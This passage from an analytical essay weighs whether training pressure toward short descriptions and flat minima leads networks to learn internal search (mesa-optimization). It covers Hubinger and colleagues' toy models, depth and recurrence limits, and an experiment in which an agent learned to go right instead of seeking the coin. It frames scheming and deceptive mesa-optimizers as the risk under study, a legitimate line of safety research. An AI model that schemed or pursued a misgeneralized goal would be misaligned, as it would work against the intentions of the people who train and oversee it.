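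Suppose one step takes 500 bits and the network has 50 layers. The search then takes 25,000 bits instead of 500. If each step extends the search by one junction, the network can only solve mazes with paths of up to 50 junctions, and listing the turns of one such path takes at most 50 bits. The search is the shorter description only if training includes more than 500 mazes. With a single maze, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example, the list is much shorter.

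Depth also limits search directly, because the network has to finish searching within its layers. Faster methods need more width. A network could double the distance it covers with each layer by tracking which pairs of places connect, but a maze with 10,000 places has about 50 million pairs. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would then favor ready-made rules of thumb over calculation at run time. They conjecture that a circuit with the smallest possible size or depth for its task can't be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve.

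Hubinger accepts that deception takes extra computation, but expects the pressure for speed to be weak. Developers build bigger models because these perform better, and in the experiments he cites, networks barely large enough to fit the training data had the worst test loss.

The limit is also less strict for a network that can use its weights repeatedly. A recurrent network stores a step once and applies it as often as needed. In the example above, such a network would need 500 bits for the search and would start saving bits overall after ten mazes. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back also reuses its weights, applying them to every token. Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that the ability to store and recall intermediate results would favor learned search. The bits saved by a flat minimum therefore have different implications for a model that answers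 at once than for one that reasons at length first.

### Search against other rules

In the experiments on grokking and memorization, networks could learn either a lookup table or a rule. Search is only one kind of rule, so a preference for rules over lookup tables doesn't imply a preference for search over other rules.

In a maze without loops, someone who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall always reaches the exit. This rule requires no record of visited places and no comparison of plans, so its description is probably shorter than that of a search algorithm. Pressure toward short descriptions would favor wall-following over search as long as the training mazes had no loops.

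Hubinger and colleagues have a separate argument for search, based on how varied the task is. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend and faces $N$ situations. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself in each situation, and divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

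$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If $P=1{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the best choice with 10 situations is $x=5$, which gives 102.5 bits per situation, compared with 100 without search. With 100 situations, it is best to devote all of $P$ to search, which gives 31.6 bits per situation, compared with 10 without search.

However, the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Modular addition has thousands of inputs, but one rule handles them all, so effort put into the rule doesn't have to be divided among them. The formula compares search with separate tuning for each situation, which is much like comparing it with a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

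It can also be hard to tell which networks search. Nanda and colleagues' network scores every possible sum and picks the one with the highest score, which sounds like the definition of an optimizer. But image classifiers also score every possible label, and Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count them as optimizers. They acknowledge that the term has no general and precise definition.

Even if a network does search, we can't tell its goal from the fact that its description is short. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" may take the same number of bits to describe, and they produce the same training loss when all the doors are red. The later exchange on counting arguments cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the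 coin. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this. Both goals were simple, and the change in the data determined which one the agent learned. Another participant objected that such agents are far too limited to scheme, so the result may not carry over to models that understand how they are being trained.

Researchers could test the preference for search by training networks on mazes without loops, where both wall-following and search succeed, and then giving them mazes with loops, where wall-following can go round in circles forever. They could also build a network of the same shape for each method, by hand or by training it on that method's outputs, and compare the networks' basin volumes on the original mazes. If search had the larger basin and ordinary training usually found it, that would support the inference from flatness to learned search. Repeating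 the comparison with recurrent networks would show how much the result depends on whether a network has to store each step separately.
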